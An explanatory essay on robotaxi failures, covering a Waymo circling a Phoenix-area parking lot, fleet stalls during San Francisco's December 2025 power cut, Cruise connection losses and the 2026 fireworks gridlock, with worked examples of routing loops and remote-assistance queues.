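On Monday, 9 December 2024, Mike Johns, an artificial intelligence consultant from the Los Angeles area, was taking a Waymo to Phoenix Sky Harbor International Airport when the car began circling a parking lot. Johns filmed the ride and posted the video on LinkedIn, where he said the car had circled eight times. *A Waymo passenger filmed his self-driving cab losing control* (Lake, 2025) reports that he first thought a friend was pranking him. *Waymo passenger nearly misses his flight after car drives in circles* (Bacon) reports that the circle was so small that he was getting dizzy by the fourth loop.

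Waymo called Johns, who had not called for help. On the video, a support agent says she was notified that the car "might be experiencing some routing issue" and asks him to open the Waymo app. He asked why she couldn't take over the car herself. NBC News' *Waymo driverless robotaxi sends airport passenger spinning in circles* quotes her reply: "I don't have an option to control the car." She said she was trying to pull it over, and two screens in the car showed that it was pausing the ride and looking for a spot to stop.

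Fox Business' *Passenger in Waymo self-driving car gets stuck circling parking lot* reports that, according to Waymo, its support team stopped the circling, the car took Johns to his destination, and the delay was just over five minutes. Johns's own estimate was similar, at five to seven minutes. Waymo did not charge him for the ride.

Waymo said a regularly scheduled software update had since dealt with the problem. It did not say what the problem was, and Gizmodo's *LA Man Says He Almost Missed His Flight* noted that the cause was unclear. Because the update was scheduled, it may have contained a specific fix or just general improvements. The agent's "routing issue" is the most specific description anyone has given, and she was passing on a notification, not an engineer's findings from the logs.

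### Conflicting reports

Johns caught his flight. The confusion began with his LinkedIn post, which first said he had missed it. He later changed the post, and on 6 January the Los Angeles Times corrected its story, *Los Angeles man is trapped in circling Waymo on way to airport* (2025), to say he had nearly missed it.

Reports also disagree about where this happened. NBC News puts the parking lot in Scottsdale. So does the local station ABC15, whose *Waymo passenger gets stuck in a roundabout on way to Sky Harbor* adds that the car was circling a roundabout inside the lot. Lake describes it as a Hertz car lot. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Waymo passenger almost misses flight after car drives in circles* says the car was circling at the airport, and Carscoops places the whole ride in Los Angeles, where Johns was flying. Scottsdale is the most likely location. Waymo says the car drove Johns to his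 destination after it stopped circling, which makes more sense if he was not already at the airport.

The location matters because Johns suspected that the airport's layout had confused the car, according to ABC13's *Man's ride to airport takes turn after Waymo gets stuck* (2025). His explanation can't be right if the car was still in Scottsdale.

The reports also disagree on how the loop ended. ABC13 says Johns "figured out a fix", and LBC says he tried to stop the car through the app. But The Autopian, a car site that went through the video, points out that the car stops seconds after he asks the agent to stop it, though he hasn't pressed anything. The video is better evidence than a retelling, and it matches Waymo's version.

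### How sensible steps can make a loop

A car can circle forever even if each of its choices looks reasonable by itself. Driving software usually has a route planner, which chooses the best roads to the destination, mainly from the map. It also has a path planner, which plans the car's position over the next few seconds, mainly from what the sensors detect. The route planner might choose an exit that the path planner rejects once the car is close enough for the sensors to detect whatever makes the exit look impassable.

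Suppose a car is driving around a ring that takes 40 seconds per lap. It has just passed the north exit, and the south exit is halfway round. The route planner compares the time to the airport by each exit:

- **By the north exit:** 40 seconds to get round to it again, then 600 seconds of driving, which makes 640.
- **By the south exit:** 20 seconds to reach it, then 700 seconds of driving on a longer road, which makes 720.

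The route planner picks the north exit, so the car passes the south one. As the car approaches the north exit, the path planner rejects that exit, perhaps because a badly parked car leaves less room than the software's safety margin requires. Stopping would block the lane and the ring ahead is clear, so the car continues. The route planner then starts over from the car's current position, which is the same as before. The costs are still 640 and 720, so it picks the north exit again.

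These numbers are invented, though eight laps of 40 seconds take 5 minutes and 20 seconds, in line with Waymo's account of the delay. The south exit would have taken only 80 seconds longer than the north one, so after two failed laps the car had wasted as much time as the longer route would have added.

The loop continues because the software does not count its failures. If engineers added a 30-second penalty to an exit each time the path planner rejected it, the north exit's total would rise to 670 seconds after one failure, 700 after two and 730 after three. The car would then leave by the south exit, having lost two minutes. The penalty would have to expire, like a remembered order from a police officer, or cars would keep avoiding the exit long after somebody had moved the badly parked car.

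Roundabouts make this kind of fault more likely. On an ordinary street, a car that can't make its turn ends up somewhere new, where the planner may find another way. A roundabout brings it back to the same place. Another lap is also short and legal, so nothing forces the software to treat it as a failure. Gizmodo mentions a Jalopnik report from the same December about an empty Waymo that went round an Arizona roundabout at least 37 times. If ABC15 is right that the parking lot had a roundabout, the two cars were stuck in similar places, which is weak evidence for a common cause.

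Waymo has published no detailed cause, so any explanation is only a possibility. The map might have been missing an exit, or the software might have set a wrong point as the next stop on the route. The software might also have switched between two exits, choosing each one too late for the car to take it. Any of these would fit the description "routing issue".

Johns's agent had received a notification, so something in Waymo's systems had flagged the car's behavior, which the simple planner in the example can't do. But the alert went to a person, and the car kept circling until she stepped in. A looping car may never trigger a request for remote assistance on its own, because at each moment it has a clear path and a route to follow.

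### The controls he had

Johns could have tried to end the ride himself. Capital One's *A Guide to Using Waymo Taxis*, which predates his ride, describes a "Pull Over" button in the app and on the passenger screen. Waymo's help page *In-car features* explains that the car will find a safe spot to stop when a rider presses it. The Autopian suspects the agent was about to direct him to this button when she asked him to open "My Trip" in the app, but he cut her off.

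He told Lake he had resisted because "this problem is between you and the car, not my phone." He had taken a Waymo only once before, for a very short ride. He also suspected the agent was a bot, because she seemed to dodge his question about whether Waymo would pay for a missed flight. To a passenger in that state, being told to open an app sounds like being put off. If the agent had begun by telling him to press "Pull Over", he might well have done it.

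The button might not have helped much, though. It sends a request to the same software that was driving in circles, and the car has to find a place to stop before it can comply. The screens showed that the car was already looking for one because of the agent. The button would also have ended the ride, and the passenger had a flight to catch.

According to ABC13, Johns also wondered whether he would have to get into the driver's seat if the car reached a tenth loop. He was right not to try, because Waymo bars passengers from that seat and he would have had to take off his seat belt and climb forward while the car was turning.

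A passenger could get out once the car had stopped. In a separate dispute covered by the Daily Dot, passengers said Waymo had let them out only after they threatened to go live on social media. Waymo denied this and said riders can always pause the ride and leave by pulling the door handle twice, once to unlock the door and again to open it. A passenger who does not know about the second pull could easily think the door is locked.

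The Autopian argues that reporters exaggerated when they called Johns "trapped", and that alarm over a few laps of a parking lot could distract from real dangers. Johns was in little danger, since he was belted into a slow car for some minutes, but he did not know how to stop it, which is most of what being trapped means for a passenger. Waymo's later design may make this worse, because a newer edition of its *In-car features* lists the "Pull over" option under "cabin preferences", where few people would look for it in a hurry.

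### Dead ends

Waymo's cars had repeated themselves before. In the autumn of 2021, they kept driving to the end of 15th Avenue in San Francisco's Richmond District, where the street stops at the Presidio, a large park, then turning around and leaving. A resident said this had been going on for six or eight weeks, according to Silicon UK. Crowe (2021) mentions in *Why Waymo’s cars keep hitting same SF dead-end street* that a local television crew caught two Waymos trying to turn around at the same time.

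A resident said that a car came "every five minutes". At that rate, even the 50 cars that came on the busiest days would all have arrived in about four hours, so they probably came in bursts.

Waymo said the cars were turning around because of Lake Street, which crosses 15th Avenue just before the dead end and was one of the "Slow Streets" where the city discourages through traffic. A car driving north on that last stretch of 15th Avenue had to turn around, because continuing along Lake Street would have ignored the city's rule. This explains the U-turns but not why the cars kept driving up a block that leads nowhere else, which a human driver would avoid after one visit unless she had business there.

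Each car in this case went in and out once, so the repetition was across the fleet rather than in any one car's route. A car's memory of its own failed attempts would have broken the loop in the example but changed nothing here, because each car obeyed the signs and drove on, which its software did not count as a failure.

The people behind the wheel told residents that "the car is programmed and they're just doing their job". They were there to prevent crashes, so they had no reason to stop a pointless but safe U-turn.

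The pattern came back in 2026 on Battleview Drive, an Atlanta cul-de-sac where empty Waymos crowded in, turned around and drove out again. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street* reports Waymo's statement that its cars wait in busy areas to reach riders quickly, and that it had already worked with its fleet partner to address the "routing behavior". Waymo did not explain what had sent the cars to that street. According to BGR, residents at one point put up a standing figure to slow traffic, which left a dozen or more cars stuck in the cul-de-sac, so a single new obstacle in the turning area was apparently enough to turn harmless repetition into a jam.

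### Advice that doesn't reach the wheels

The agent who spoke to Johns worked in rider support, the team that talks to passengers, and she may not have had the tools that remote assistance staff use. Those tools also have limits, even when a helper is handling only one car.

Fortune (2023) published a reporter's account of a trip in a Cruise car called Peaches, which drove away from his destination until the screen showed it was 20 minutes off. A Cruise employee apologized and said the car had new instructions to take him there. It headed the right way for a while, then made the same error. The example of the two exits suggests why this could happen. Entering the same destination again doesn't change the planner's costs, so the planner makes the same choice when the car gets back to the place where it went wrong. Cruise has not disclosed the cause, so this too is only a guess.

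In Atlanta in the autumn of 2026, a car did not follow a Waymo employee's advice at all. Attack of the Fanboy describes a video that Lou Pizzichillo, a pastor, posted of his first Waymo ride. The car stopped at the parking lot exit, which had a height beam with a row of hanging chains. It then began a three-point turn and stopped sideways across a two-lane road, while other cars steered around it. The employee tried to get the software to "detect that there is a way out of here", then said he would bring in a specialist because the car was "not taking my suggestion". The account relies on Pizzichillo's own posts, and the site could not verify Waymo's side of it.

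If the account is accurate, the employee correctly judged that the car could get out, and the car still didn't move. Waymo presents the software's ability to reject advice as a safeguard, but the software checks the advice against the same detections that made it stop. If it has mistaken the chains, or anything else, for a barrier, it will reject a good path for the same reason it couldn't find one itself.

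A better-documented case of help that worked for only a few minutes happened during a flood in Atlanta in May 2026. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports that Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the newspaper, got stuck in water three times on what should have been a 20-minute commute. The car first tried to pull over for safety and ended up in a flooded church parking lot. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, and it got out by itself after 5 to 10 minutes of jerking and stopping. Under a bridge it then took the right-hand lane, where the water was deeper, although cars in the left-hand lane were getting through.

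Knudsen said an agent had to reverse the car out of the water on the first and third occasions. Waymo says its staff do not steer the cars. Both may be true, since a passenger can't tell whether a person is backing the car up or the software is following a path that a person has drawn. Either way, the help got the car out of one flooded spot but did not make it less likely to enter the next. Waymo had recalled its cars over flooded roads earlier that month, and it told the newspaper that this storm had flooded streets before any flash flood advisory went out. An unverified report describes another Waymo moving back and forth at a flooded street in Phoenix that year.

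When advice fails, someone has to go to the car. Waymo tells riders that its roadside crew will reach a stopped car "within a few minutes" and drive them to their destination. The first estimate Knudsen got was 54 minutes. After she spoke to an agent, an Uber with a human driver picked her up in about 20 minutes. The car later started moving again without a tow.

Some of Pizzichillo's viewers were shocked that the employee could only make a suggestion, not override the car. An override would probably have moved his car, but it would also have removed the software's check on bad advice, and staff can be wrong, as in the Austin school bus case. Staff could have a narrower power that leaves the driving to the software. In the example of the two exits, an employee who could add a 100-second penalty to the north exit would raise its total to 740 seconds, and the car would leave by the south exit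 on the same lap.

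## Many robotaxis stopping at once

An agent can help when one car is in trouble, as when Mike Johns had one on the line while his Waymo circled the parking lot. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymos sent so many requests for help that the staff fell behind, and cars stood at intersections until somebody responded.

On an ordinary day, requests for help come from cars with unrelated problems, which makes them easy to plan for. Suppose that in any given minute each of Waymo's 3,000 cars has a 1% chance of needing a person. About 30 cars then need one at a time, and rarely more than 50, so the roughly 70 staff on duty are enough. Now suppose that 800 of the cars are in one city, where a power cut raises the chance to 10%. The expected number jumps to 102, and there are not enough people. (The percentages are invented.)

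Robotaxis can fail together because they depend on the same helpers or network, or because they run the same software. The power cut mainly exposed their dependence on the same helpers.

### The power cut of 20 December 2025

On the Saturday before Christmas, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, including traffic lights. The outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked about two hours later, affecting some 130,000 customers, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025).

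Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as California requires of human drivers. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from three days later, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But some cars first sent remote assistance a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo says the software normally keeps driving while it waits for an answer. At a dark signal, the car stays stopped while it waits, because going ahead by mistake could put it in front of cross traffic.

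Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with the CPUC on 30 January that its cars had no "notable issues" with the dark signals in the first hours. At about 5 p.m., it said, the requests began to far exceed their usual number, answers took longer, and some cars stayed where they were. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m., began parking its cars or calling them back to the depot, and resumed service the next day.

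Michele Riva was a minute from home when his Waymo stopped in front of a busy intersection, according to *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025). Riva tried customer support for about three minutes, then gave up and walked. He thought the car had stopped because so many people were crossing the street.

Waymo has not explained why the requests surged at 5 p.m. rather than at 3, when the outage peaked. The sun set just before 5 that day. After dark, with the street lights out, the cars would have had more trouble telling an unlit signal from one their cameras had failed to detect. Evening traffic may also have made the intersections harder for the cars to interpret. Both explanations are guesses, but the number of unlit signals alone doesn't account for the timing.

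### What the city recorded

The fullest account of the effects is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed for itself and the city's emergency, fire and police departments. It lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo blocked city transit vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes.

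Three incidents held up the fire department:

- At 2:20 p.m., the first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo blocking traffic. Firefighters had to move it to make room for other units.
- At 5:14 p.m., dispatchers sent an ambulance to an address near Seventh and Natoma Streets. A disabled Waymo stopped it on the way, and it arrived 40 minutes late.
- At 5:32 p.m., crews set out for a fire in Chinatown, where a Waymo blocked Grant Avenue. A dispatcher called Waymo at 5:43 to have it removed and was still on hold ten minutes later.

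The city's filing doesn't include what happened to the patient. Waymo's explanation doesn't account for the car at the substation, which was in the way almost three hours before the requests piled up. That car may have stopped for the same undisclosed reasons as the cars at fire scenes in 2023.

While the dispatcher waited, Mayor Daniel Lurie was texting Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, about the car on Grant Avenue. She answered his first messages with a thumbs-up emoji, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026), a reprint from the San Francisco Chronicle. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times that day, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline had also failed on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls without an effective response and Waymo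 dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

Reports from the public and from city staff peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides. Suspending rides stops new trips, but it doesn't free cars that are already stuck, and the others still have to pass more dark signals on their way back to the depot. Some of Waymo's facilities had also lost power, and a widely shared video showed Waymos stopped with their blinkers on outside a depot in the Mission District.

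### Stops and cars

At a CPUC hearing on 9 January, Waymo's lawyer cited trade secrets and declined to say how many cars had stalled, which drew "skeptical chuckles" from the audience, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo disclosed that 829 of its cars had driven in the area affected by the blackout between noon and 11 p.m. and had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more.

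Many reports gave the number of those stops as the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), for example, mentions more than 1,500 confused robotaxis. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars had entered the area, so some must have stopped more than once.

The number of stops is a poor measure of the disruption. It includes waits in ordinary traffic, and more than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. But it leaves out stops shorter than two minutes, and the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026) rightly objected that a much shorter stop can block an intersection when the traffic lights are out. The alliance, whose members compete with Waymo, also listed information the company had withheld, including the number of confirmation requests, how long the answers took and how many cars had stalled at intersections.

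Waymo and the city also disagree about how often public crews moved the stopped cars. Waymo counts 62 retrievals by its own roadside crews or tow trucks, and two other cases in which emergency crews had to move a car. The city has records of at least four incidents in which its crews moved a car.

### How the queue grows

The numbers in this example are invented because Waymo has not published the number of requests. Suppose 500 cars are driving in a part of a city that has lost power, and each reaches a dark traffic signal every two minutes, for a total of 250 encounters a minute. If the cars ask for help in 4% of these encounters, they send 10 requests a minute. Fifteen helpers who each need a minute per request can answer 15 a minute, so they keep up.

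If the share rises to 8%, twenty requests arrive a minute, the helpers still answer 15, and the backlog grows by 5 a minute. After half an hour, about 150 cars are waiting.

The true backlog grows more slowly, because a stopped car reaches no more signals and so sends no new requests. If *W* cars have stopped, the other 500 − *W* send 0.04 × (500 − *W*) requests a minute. The helpers can answer 15 a minute, so the backlog grows by 5 − 0.04 × *W* cars a minute. After half an hour, about 90 cars are waiting instead of 150. The backlog levels off when 125 cars, a quarter of the total, are stopped in the road, because the 375 still moving then send only as many requests as the helpers can answer. By then, each car that asks for help waits about eight minutes.

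In this example the helpers fall behind once the share exceeds 6%. A company that has seen only small outages may therefore not know how close it is to the limit. Waymo wrote that it had introduced the confirmation checks early on, out of caution, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

Slow answers are as harmful as extra requests. If only 4% of encounters lead to a request but each request takes two minutes to answer, the 15 helpers can answer 7.5 a minute. The backlog again levels off at 125 cars, and each car waits about 17 minutes.

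That may be closer to what happened in San Francisco. The 7,000 crossings in the six hours or so before Waymo suspended rides averaged only about 20 a minute. Even if every car had requested help at every signal, 70 people taking a minute per request could have answered them all. The requests did bunch up after 5 p.m., and some of the staff were serving other cities, but a long backlog is hard to explain unless requests took much longer than usual to answer or the cars also needed help with the traffic around them. The helpers would then have been dealing with a traffic jam as well as confirming that lights were out.

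### Robotaxis blocking robotaxis

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed in pictures from that evening that some Waymos were blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he argues that clearing such a jam may require unblocking certain cars first, which is difficult if the company treats each car as independent rather than part of a larger system.

Suppose ten Waymos are lined up at a dark traffic signal. The front car requests confirmation that it may go, and each car behind it requests help determining whether the stationary car ahead is parked. If staff answer in random order, they will answer an average of 4.5 other requests before the front car's. Those earlier answers won't get any cars moving, because each of those cars is still behind another Waymo. Some may have to send another request once the line moves. A system that recognized the line as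 one problem would send the front car's request to staff first.

Four lines of stopped cars around a city block are harder still to clear. If each line is waiting for the next one to move, answering one car's request for help achieves nothing, even if the advice is sensible for that car. Somebody has to get one of the lines to back up.

The taxi drivers' filing includes a photograph of at least ten Waymos lined up on Broadway in North Beach. That stretch has a stop sign, not a traffic light, so a dark signal at the next corner can't be the whole reason for the line. The drivers' representative, Mark Gruberg, recalls being stuck for many minutes behind five Waymos in an alley because the first one would not turn. According to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, six Waymos blocked an intersection at Fisherman's Wharf during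 the power cut and seven blocked a street at Alamo Square.

Smith wrote most of his post before Waymo gave its explanation, and he labeled his other ideas as speculation. One was that the cars' software might have rejected the staff's advice. Another was that Waymo might have sorted and assigned requests poorly, which could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Waymo's later account supports the shortage and doesn't rule out poor sorting. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that Waymo has since created a kind of triage for operational problems, which suggests that it saw room for improvement there.

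Smith also wants a lower limit on what counts as a minimal risk condition. If a car waits for help by pausing in a live lane where a human driver would not, he thinks it arguably has Level 3 automation, which requires a person ready to take over, rather than Level 4. The Level 3 label is awkward for a car with nobody in the driver's seat, but he has a point about the cars at the dark signals, which could not finish the maneuver without a person and had not moved out of the way.

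### What changed afterwards

Waymo's main remedy was to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there would need to send fewer requests about dark signals. By the end of January it could do this, and it had also set up an alert for sudden rises in such requests. In the invented example, if marking the region cut the share of encounters that lead to a request from 8% to 1%, only 2.5 requests would arrive a minute, and three helpers could handle them.

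William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, had argued for something similar, telling the Chronicle that the cars could have cleared the jams if Waymo had let them cross without the extra check. But the check helps keep the cars from mistaking a working signal for a dead one. The sun's glare or a truck may hide a signal's light, and a car that then treats the signal as a four-way stop could drive out in front of traffic with a green light. Power also comes back one district at a time, so if a region stayed marked for too long, the cars would be too likely to treat a signal there as dead.

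At a city hearing on 2 March, Waymo apologized and said it had rolled out the updates. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response, took "full responsibility for the communication gaps". He could not say how many extra staff Waymo had hired for surges, and he would not commit to having Waymo's software directly receive the fire department's messages about areas to avoid. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how the company could justify relying on operators in the Philippines in an emergency. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, replied that their location had made no difference. He is probably right, since the length of a queue depends on how many people answer and how fast.

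The update removes one trigger, but only another large power cut would test it. An earthquake or a flood would lead to different requests from the cars, and staff would again have to answer them all at once. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specializes in self-driving car safety, called the December failure "entirely foreseeable". Matthew Wansley, a law professor, wants regulators to make the companies rehearse emergencies in simulations.

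No regulator seems to have published findings on the cause, so the explanation comes from Waymo's own filing. In December the CPUC said it was "looking into specifics", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. San Francisco asked the commission to address disaster planning early in its new proceeding on robotaxis. But the CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a September proposal, covers other matters, such as airports and permit reinstatement, and leaves the proceeding open. The recalls Waymo has filed since the power cut concern flooded roads, closed freeway lanes and police hand signals.

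Since 1 July 2026, state law has required companies to run a hotline on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds.

### Cruise's lost connections

On 20 December the Waymos could apparently contact their remote helpers but had to wait for a response. Cruise's cars had twice stopped in clusters after losing their connection.

Late on 28 June 2022, a group of Cruise cars stopped around Gough and Fulton Streets in San Francisco, and employees had to come and drive them away. Cruise apologized and said only that an issue had made some of its cars "cluster together". Wired later reported, from leaked internal messages, that over about 90 minutes nearly 60 cars across the city had lost contact with a Cruise server and stopped working. Staff had also lost the remote tool for moving stopped cars out of the way. Cruise did not publish a technical account, so the leaked messages are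 the best evidence of the cause.

The second cluster formed in North Beach on the night of 11 August 2023, a day after the CPUC's vote on round-the-clock fares. About ten cars stalled and blocked traffic. Cruise said a large event had strained the wireless network and delayed its connection to the cars. The event was the Outside Lands music festival in Golden Gate Park, several miles from North Beach. A festival crowd can overload nearby cell towers, but it is less clear how it would slow the network on the other side of the city. Cruise released no data that would settle the question.

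A robotaxi's driving software runs on computers in the car, and Waymo says its cars can pull over after losing contact with staff. But a car without a connection can't ask for help, and California's rules for testing driverless cars require a communication link to a remote operator. An engineer could reasonably decide that a car should stop when it loses its link. If cars stop right where they are, though, they block streets wherever the network fails.

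A lost network is worse than a shortage of helpers because the company can't fix it by calling in more staff. In the queue example, if the 500 cars lost their link to the helpers, half would have stopped after about 35 minutes, even at the lower rate of 4%. Somebody would then have to travel to each stopped car. Smith said the Waymos would have been in this position too if the power cut had taken down all wireless communications. He did not know whether Waymo has a backup, such as links through several cellular networks.

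### Two Waymos and one pickup

Cars that run the same software can make the same mistake even when they don't need remote help or a data connection. On 11 December 2023, a Waymo in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling. The tow truck did not pull over, and a few minutes later another Waymo hit the same pickup. Waymo reported minor damage and no injuries. Neither robotaxi was carrying a passenger.

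Waymo explained the cause in February 2024, when it filed its first recall with NHTSA. The tow truck was improperly towing the pickup, which faced backward and was angled across a center turn lane and a traffic lane. The software wrongly predicted the pickup's path because the pickup was not pointing in the direction that it and the tow truck were moving.

Prediction software can usually assume that a vehicle travels roughly along its own length, because wheels roll that way. Suppose a pickup is towed along a road at 25 mph while angled 20 degrees to it. If the software makes the usual assumption, its prediction for one second ahead will be almost 4 meters to the side of the pickup's real position, about the width of a lane. The planner could then treat the lane as clear while the pickup is still in it. Waymo has not published the calculation its software made, so this example only illustrates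 the type of error.

Both collisions had the same cause, but the second car did not react to the first, unlike the Waymos in San Francisco that honked in response to each other. If one human driver in a thousand would misjudge that pickup, and drivers' errors are independent, the chance that two particular drivers in a row both misjudge it is one in a million. If instead one software version in a thousand has the fault, every car running that version has it, so the chance that two cars in a row with the same version both misjudge the pickup stays close to one in a thousand.

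All the cars had the same fault from the start, and each kept it until it was updated. Waymo began installing the correction on 20 December, nine days after the collisions, and finished on 12 January. The recall covered 444 vehicles. Waymo could have sent out a warning about that particular tow truck within minutes, but only if someone had recognized that the first collision came from a fault the next car would repeat.

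### The Fourth of July, 2026

Waymo prepared for the 4 July 2026 fireworks on San Francisco's waterfront, which drew more than 100,000 people. It sent an employee to the city's emergency operations center, agreed to limit where riders could order its cars, and put together a team that could move stuck cars by hand. Reports of stalled Waymos still came in more than two hours before the show began, according to *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, a New York Times article published in The Star.

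The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, an entry in an online registry of incidents, mentions no injuries. The Waymos blocked intersections, and some drivers were stuck behind them for more than three hours. Several of the cars ran out of battery and stayed for two hours because tow trucks could not get through the traffic. At least two Waymos drove over exploding fireworks, and one of those caught fire.

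Waymo acknowledged that its cars had contributed to the congestion and blamed "a number of factors", which it did not name. The gridlock best fits the problem of shared helpers, although this time the most important helpers were on the street. On an ordinary night, a tow truck can usually reach a single stalled car. On 4 July many cars needed rescuing in the same few streets at the same time, and the jam they were part of kept the rescuers out. As in Smith's argument, the order mattered, because a tow truck has to clear the cars nearest the edge before it can reach those in the middle.

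The shared network is a less likely cause. A crowd that size could have strained it, as Cruise claimed happened at the festival in 2023, but nobody has reported that the cars lost contact. Shared software may explain the fireworks incident, since two cars made the same error on the same night. That error would fit Koopman's comment to the Times that such cars often fail to recognize they are in trouble and so don't ask for help.

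Four days later NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote that driverless cars showed "a clear pattern" of interfering with police, firefighters and paramedics. Lurie asked the state to set standards for how the cars operate during major events and emergencies. At the end of July he backed a federal bill that would require a staffed hotline for emergency crews.

Taking the cars off the road early means that far fewer can get stuck at once, so fewer helpers are needed, but it leaves riders without a car when the weather is at its worst. Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at about 11 a.m. on 18 November 2026, when a storm flooded streets there. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reports that one Waymo temporarily blocked a flooded intersection in San Francisco and that another was disabled that morning on a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard.

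## Which of these errors a human driver would make

Human drivers also get stuck on flooded streets, so a Waymo stranded in a storm is weak evidence about whether machines make different errors from people. A robotaxi that honks at parked cars for an hour looks stranger, but an error is distinctive to machines only if the situation would not have troubled a competent driver, the car responded badly, and the whole fleet shares the fault.

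The table applies these tests to eight cases. The "Cause" column gives the grade of evidence for each explanation.

| Case | Trigger | The car's response | Cause | Nearest human counterpart | Would it trouble a competent driver? | Did the car register trouble and respond sensibly? | Would the whole fleet do the same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone | Someone puts a traffic cone on the hood | Stops, flashes its lights, stays | Undisclosed | A driver who stops and gets out to remove it | Briefly | Yes in stopping, no in staying | Probably |
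| Concrete | A freshly paved block | Drives in | Undisclosed | A distracted driver who misses the closure | No, if the city's account of the cones is right | No | Unknown |
| Fire scenes | Engines, hoses and tape across a street | Stops in the way, or drives on | Mostly undisclosed | A driver who freezes at a siren or drives over a hose | Sometimes | Mixed | Probably |
| Hand signals | Traffic hides an officer who has signaled "stop" | Stops, then sets off and hits a vehicle | Filed | An impatient driver who edges out too soon | No | At first | Yes |
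| Honking | Another Waymo backs up nearby | Honks, again and again | Stated | Drivers honking over a parking space | No | No | Yes |
| Circling | Unknown, in a parking lot | Drives eight laps | Undisclosed | A lost driver who misses an exit | Probably not | No, though an alert reached staff | Unknown |
| Power cut | Dark traffic signals | Some cars wait for staff to confirm | Filed | A timid driver at a four-way stop | Somewhat | Yes in asking, no in blocking the road | Yes |
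| Towed pickup | A pickup on tow, backward and at an angle | Hits it, as does another Waymo | Filed | A driver who misjudges a trailer's path | Hardly | No | Yes |

Only the errors involving hand signals, honking and the towed pickup look unlike human errors in every respect. Waymo has explained all three, which probably helps explain why they stand out, since outsiders can seldom tell whether a whole fleet shares a fault until the company explains it. The concrete and circling cases might also qualify if Cruise and Waymo had disclosed more. The other cases are mixed, since stopping for the cone was right and many people hesitate at a siren or a dark traffic signal.

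Human drivers also make a version of every error in the table, but in most cases their behavior resembles the robotaxi's for only a few seconds, until they get out, back up or ask somebody what is going on.

### How people go wrong

The usual figures on human driver error come from a national survey of crashes between 2005 and 2007. Safe Home Alabama's *Traffic Safety Facts 2015* describes a weighted sample of 5,470 crashes, representing about 2.19 million nationwide. Investigators recorded a "critical reason" for each crash, meaning the last event in the chain that led to it. NHTSA assigned that reason to the driver in about 94% of crashes, but added that it did not intend "to blame the driver for causing the crash". Bad lighting or a badly designed road may have contributed earlier.

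NHTSA (2015) breaks down the drivers' share by type of error. Recognition errors, such as inattention, distraction or not looking properly, made up about 41%. Decision errors, such as misjudging a gap, made up 33%, and performance errors, such as steering too sharply, 11%. The rest includes drivers who fell asleep.

A robotaxi does not text or nod off, and its sensors cover all sides at once, so it should avoid many of the recognition errors. It can still miss or misclassify things. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a study of simulated perception faults, lists chains and poles that Waymos failed to detect and stationary or partly hidden pedestrians whom Cruise cars hit. Human drivers also miss chains and pedestrians, but they less often brake hard for something that isn't there, as cars with Tesla's driver-assistance system have done.

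An investigator who coded the towed-pickup collisions the same way, with the software as the driver, would probably record a decision error, because the software assumed the wrong path for another vehicle. People often make this type of error, though it is odd that a towed pickup caused it.

Most of the eight cases could not appear in a survey of crashes, because they involved no crash. A person who drove around a parking lot five times looking for the exit would not appear either. The statistics on human error therefore cover errors that caused harm, while the public record of robotaxis is full of harmless episodes that somebody happened to film. Comparing the two makes people look more dangerous, and robotaxis stranger, than a fair count would.

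People also drive into wet concrete, and local news stations report it, but no agency seems to count these cases. Without a count, nobody can say whether a Cruise car was more likely per mile to do it than a person. Human drivers also go past cordons. Five other vehicles illegally passed the school bus in Austin, and the worst hose accident in San Francisco's filing involved an ordinary car.

The reasons probably differ, however. A driver who steers around a barrier usually knows it's a barrier but is in a hurry, drunk, or convinced that it's meant for somebody else. In Reason's terms, that is a violation. The Cruise cars that drove through caution tape on Clay Street had no such motive and may not have detected the tape.

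### Strange triggers and strange aftermaths

Developers can give software few examples of a cone on the hood or a pickup being towed backward at an angle, so failures in these cases mainly show that training on past traffic is a poor substitute for general knowledge. A human driver who had never seen a pickup towed that way would still know that it moves with the tow truck.

A car backing into a space, a siren and a parking lot exit are ordinary, and the odd part of those cases was what happened next. A human driver blocking a fire engine goes red, mouths "sorry" and tries to get out of the way. The crew can see from her embarrassment that she has noticed them and will move as soon as she can. The Cruise car on Post Street had its hazard lights on, so the crew could tell that something was wrong but not whether the car was about to move.

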